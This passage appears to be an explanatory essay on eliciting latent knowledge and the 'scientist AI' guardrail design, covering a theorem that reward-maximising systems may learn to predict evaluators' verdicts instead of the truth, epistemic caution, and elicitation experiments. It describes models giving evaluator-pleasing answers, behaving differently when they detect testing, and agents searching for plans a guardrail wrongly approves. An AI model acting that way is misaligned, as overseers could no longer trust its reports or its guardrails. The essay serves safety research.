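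In their model, an evaluator rewards each answer that matches the evaluator's own best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the system can learn to predict, under some technical conditions every system that earns the highest reward will copy those mistakes. The main theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. For example, an engineer might correctly label every program in a training set but miss subtler faults in other programs. A system could earn full reward on the training set either by detecting faults or by predicting the engineer's verdict. If training may return any system that performs perfectly on the training set, it may return one that predicts verdicts, so even perfect feedback doesn't guarantee an honest system.

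The theorem assumes that feedback depends only on what the evaluator can observe, and that training is "indifferent", meaning that, as far as the developers know, it could return any system that performs perfectly. It also assumes that people and the system describe the world with the same variables and that every question has one clear meaning. The last two assumptions make the problem easier than it would be in practice.

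Friedl and colleagues consider only systems that assert a single answer, such as "the sun is shining", but a similar argument applies to probabilities. If every label in training is correct, the probability that a statement is true equals the probability that the evaluator will accept it. A predictor that reports the first probability will therefore have the same reliability diagram as one that reports the second, and the same score under any proper scoring rule.

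Probabilities are also more sensitive to labelling errors than single answers. Suppose 0.1% of actions cause harm, and 1% of labels are wrong at random. "Harmless" is still the best single answer for every action. But about 1.1% of actions will be labelled "harmful", so the forecast that scores best under a proper scoring rule is 1.1%, eleven times the true risk.

The proof identifies a dishonest system that training may return, but it doesn't estimate how often this would happen, so an honest system may still be the likely result. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that training would produce the direct translator, since the system already has to represent what is happening in order to predict it. But a system trained on human writing also needs a good model of what people believe, which is most of what a human simulator requires. The theorem doesn't establish which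 tendency is stronger. It also doesn't cover training methods that examine a system's internal activity as well as its behaviour.

### The scientist AI's reply

Friedl and colleagues, including Francis Rhys Ward, write that their results also apply to the scientist AI. Ward is also an author of the 2026 paper on the scientist AI's design, in which Bengio and colleagues reply that the design describes hidden facts in the same language as observed ones. "This compound is toxic" has the same wording whether a laboratory measured the toxicity or somebody merely claimed it. The Predictor can therefore learn what such statements mean from cases with measurements and apply that meaning to cases without them.

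Hidden statements must also help explain the records. Suppose ten chemists each report that a compound is toxic, each is right 90% of the time, and the compound had a 50% chance of being toxic. If the reports depend on a shared hidden fact, whether the compound is toxic, the chance that all ten say "toxic" is about 17%. That is almost 180 times the chance if each report were a separate coin toss, which is about 0.1%, so the shared fact explains the agreement much better.

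But the hidden statement "chemists accept that this compound is toxic" could explain the agreement just as well. Only other evidence can distinguish the two explanations, such as experiments whose results depend on the compound and not on anyone's opinion of it. Bengio and colleagues rely on such evidence to discourage misinterpretations, and they also expect misinterpretations to need longer descriptions. This is a good reason to expect correct interpretations in chemistry, but a weaker one for people's intentions, because most records of intentions are claims by the people themselves or by others.

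Whether the theorem applies to the design depends on the training objective, whose exact form Bengio and colleagues leave open. The theorem wouldn't apply if training fully matched the Predictor to the posterior on every query, as the design requires, because such training wouldn't be indifferent. In practice, though, the objective could affect the Predictor's answers about unobserved statements only indirectly, through how well those statements explain the records, and nobody has shown that this is enough.

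Bengio and colleagues accept that the Predictor's internal activity could contain information that the Explainer can't put into words. They argue that safety doesn't require eliciting all of it, since a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They give the example of a chatbot that harms 100 users through 100 risky exchanges with each. If 1% of Predictors underestimated the harm of any given exchange, and these errors were independent, the share that did so for all 10,000 exchanges would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

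They point out that their theorem doesn't assume errors are independent. This matters for a human simulator, because a single misinterpretation, such as reading "harmful" as "what a reviewer would call harmful", could cause all 10,000 errors at once. They argue that such harmful misinterpretations should be rare among possible Predictors, and that nothing in training rewards these misinterpretations for the harm they cause. They haven't yet tested this.

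### Epistemic caution

In a talk, Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, set a more modest goal than revealing everything the system has worked out. The system may answer "unknown" when it could have said more, but people should be able to trust it when it is confident. The formal version of this goal is epistemic caution. For a chosen level ρ between 0 and 1, a query counts as a failure if

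Q(y | x) > 1 − ρ/2 while P_n(y | x) < 1 − ρ,

or if

Q(y | x) < ρ/2 while P_n(y | x) > ρ.

With ρ = 0.1, the Predictor fails if it assigns a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or a probability below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. It is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of queries it fails on shrinks to zero as training continues.

Future harm is rarely certain either way, so Bengio suggests asking whether its posterior probability lies within a given range. The data and the prior determine the answer. If Q is known to be within δ of the posterior, a guardrail that must keep risk below 5% can accept any estimate below 5% − δ, which is 4% when δ is one percentage point. With the same δ and a limit of 0.1%, no estimate is low enough to accept.

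Bengio and colleagues prove that their Predictor becomes epistemically cautious, but the proof assumes most of its conclusion. They assume that δ_t shrinks to zero as training continues, and that the share of queries received in use on which Q and P_n differ by more than δ_t also falls to zero. Every failure involves a difference of more than ρ/2. Once δ_t is smaller than ρ/2, every failure is among those queries, so failures must become rare too.

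This assumption covers the full mix of queries in use, so tests on checkable questions can't establish it. If 2% of those queries are uncheckable and the Predictor is confidently wrong on all of them, its failure rate is at least 2%, even if it never fails on the other 98%.

### Searching for the exceptions

Bengio and colleagues concede that, after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may be overconfident on some rare queries. They compare this to a well-established scientific theory that fails when experiments reach untested conditions. A low failure rate might be acceptable if users met such queries only by chance, but some users and AI agents will search for them.

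Suppose a guardrail wrongly approves one in 10,000 dangerous plans. If ordinary users submit 100,000 plans and 100 of them are dangerous, the guardrail will approve 0.01 dangerous plans on average. Suppose instead that an AI agent looks for the most profitable plan, and the 100,000 most profitable ones are all dangerous. If it submits them in turn, the guardrail will approve about ten, and the agent can carry out the first one approved. The guardrail's error rate is the same in both cases. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive anyone, just as the vault's system would find camera tampering by searching for videos that look good.

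Epistemic caution offers little protection against an attacker because it concerns a fixed mix of queries, while an attacker can choose queries after seeing how the current Predictor answers. More training could make exceptions rarer and slower to find without ever removing them all. Ruling out such attacks would require limiting the Predictor's error on every query, or at least on every query an attacker could find. The paper leaves adversarial queries outside its scope. In the talk, Bengio said that developers would have to design agents that don't exploit weaknesses in the guardrail.

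Evaluators can run similar searches on questions with known answers and report how many attempts it takes to find a confident error. They can't do this for uncheckable questions, because they wouldn't recognise an error.

### Experiments with hidden answers

Researchers can use held-out questions as stand-ins for uncheckable ones. Early results were encouraging. In 2024, Peter Hase and colleagues found that language models trained on easy questions often answered hard questions about as well as models trained on hard questions.

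*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) went further by using no human labels. Its method searches for true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. The researchers used it to train models to judge the quality of other models' answers. With 5,000 unlabelled examples, the method beat training on 512 human labels by an average of 15.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 6% for Claude 4 Sonnet. On two difficult test sets, however, most models did little better than chance. A version of Claude 4 Sonnet trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. The method can only bring out abilities a model already has.

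In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues deliberately trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. They trained probes, simple formulas that read an answer from a model's internal activity, on questions without that name. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. The models had therefore kept much of the information needed for the right answers. But they had learned to give false answers in only a short period of extra training. A system that had learned from the start to report what judges accept might not represent the truth in a form that a probe could read as easily.

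Fabien Roger and colleagues built a closer imitation of the vault in the same year. In their four data sets, several measurements indicate whether something happened, but in some cases tampering makes all the measurements falsely positive. Their methods for detecting the tampering beat simple baselines on most of the data sets but fell short of the best possible performance.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that many earlier tests were too easy. They evaluated a range of methods under three more realistic conditions.

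| Condition | Example | What a good method should do |
|---|---|---|
| Something is more prominent than truth | A character in the question agrees with one of two solutions, chosen at random | Ignore the character and identify the correct solution |
| The training examples are nearly all of one kind | 99% or 100% of the training examples are safe computer commands | Still rank safe commands above malicious ones |
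| Some questions have no factual answer | Political opinions are mixed with mathematics problems | Be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the opinions |

All the existing methods did significantly worse under these conditions than on ordinary data, and none was reliable under any of them. Combining several methods helped only partly. On political statements, most methods sorted by political leaning instead of accuracy. Some of these methods look for a feature that has opposite values for a statement and its negation. Truth has this property, but so does whether a conservative would agree with the statement, so the property can't be used to distinguish the two.

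Canavan and colleagues used Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which answered without step-by-step reasoning, so current models may do better. Most of these experiments test accuracy, or whether true statements score higher than false ones. Halving every probability leaves the ranking unchanged, so even a perfect ranking wouldn't show that the probabilities are calibrated.

A test closer to the scientist AI's design would remove all measurements of toxicity from the training records but keep what people wrote about each compound. Evaluators could then choose 20 compounds that chemists had called safe although other evidence suggested a risk. Suppose a predictor that follows the evidence gives each a 40% chance of being toxic, while one that follows the chemists gives 5%. If the removed measurements show that eight are toxic, the likelihood ratio is about 68,000 to 1 in favour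 of the first predictor, assuming the cases are independent. Questions on which the predictors agree would not distinguish them, however many there were. Evaluators must choose the compounds before looking at the measurements, or they would reward a predictor that always contradicts experts.

Success would show that the predictor isn't simply imitating those chemists, but it could still be imitating better-informed judges, including the evaluators who wrote the test. Recent models also often infer that they are probably being tested. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that some change their behaviour as a result, so test results are a weaker guide to how models behave in use.

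### Questions answered later

Some questions that can't be checked now can be checked later. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose existence and position astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846, Johann Galle observed Neptune through a telescope, about one degree from its predicted position.

Urbain Le Verrier, who had made that prediction, later applied similar reasoning to irregularities in Mercury's orbit and proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Astronomers searched for decades without finding it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the irregularities with general relativity. Le Verrier's method had worked before, but it failed here because the irregularities came from an error in the theory of gravity.

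Evaluators could use the same kind of delay to test a predictor. They could ask it now about intentions and hidden causes that archives, court records or better instruments may later reveal, store its answers securely, and score them when the evidence arrives. But the questions that get resolved may differ from those that never are. For instance, people who hide their intentions successfully leave fewer records. A predictor that reports what judges will accept once the archives open would also pass every such test. Its answers would differ from those of a predictor that reports what the data support, but only on questions that the archives never settle.
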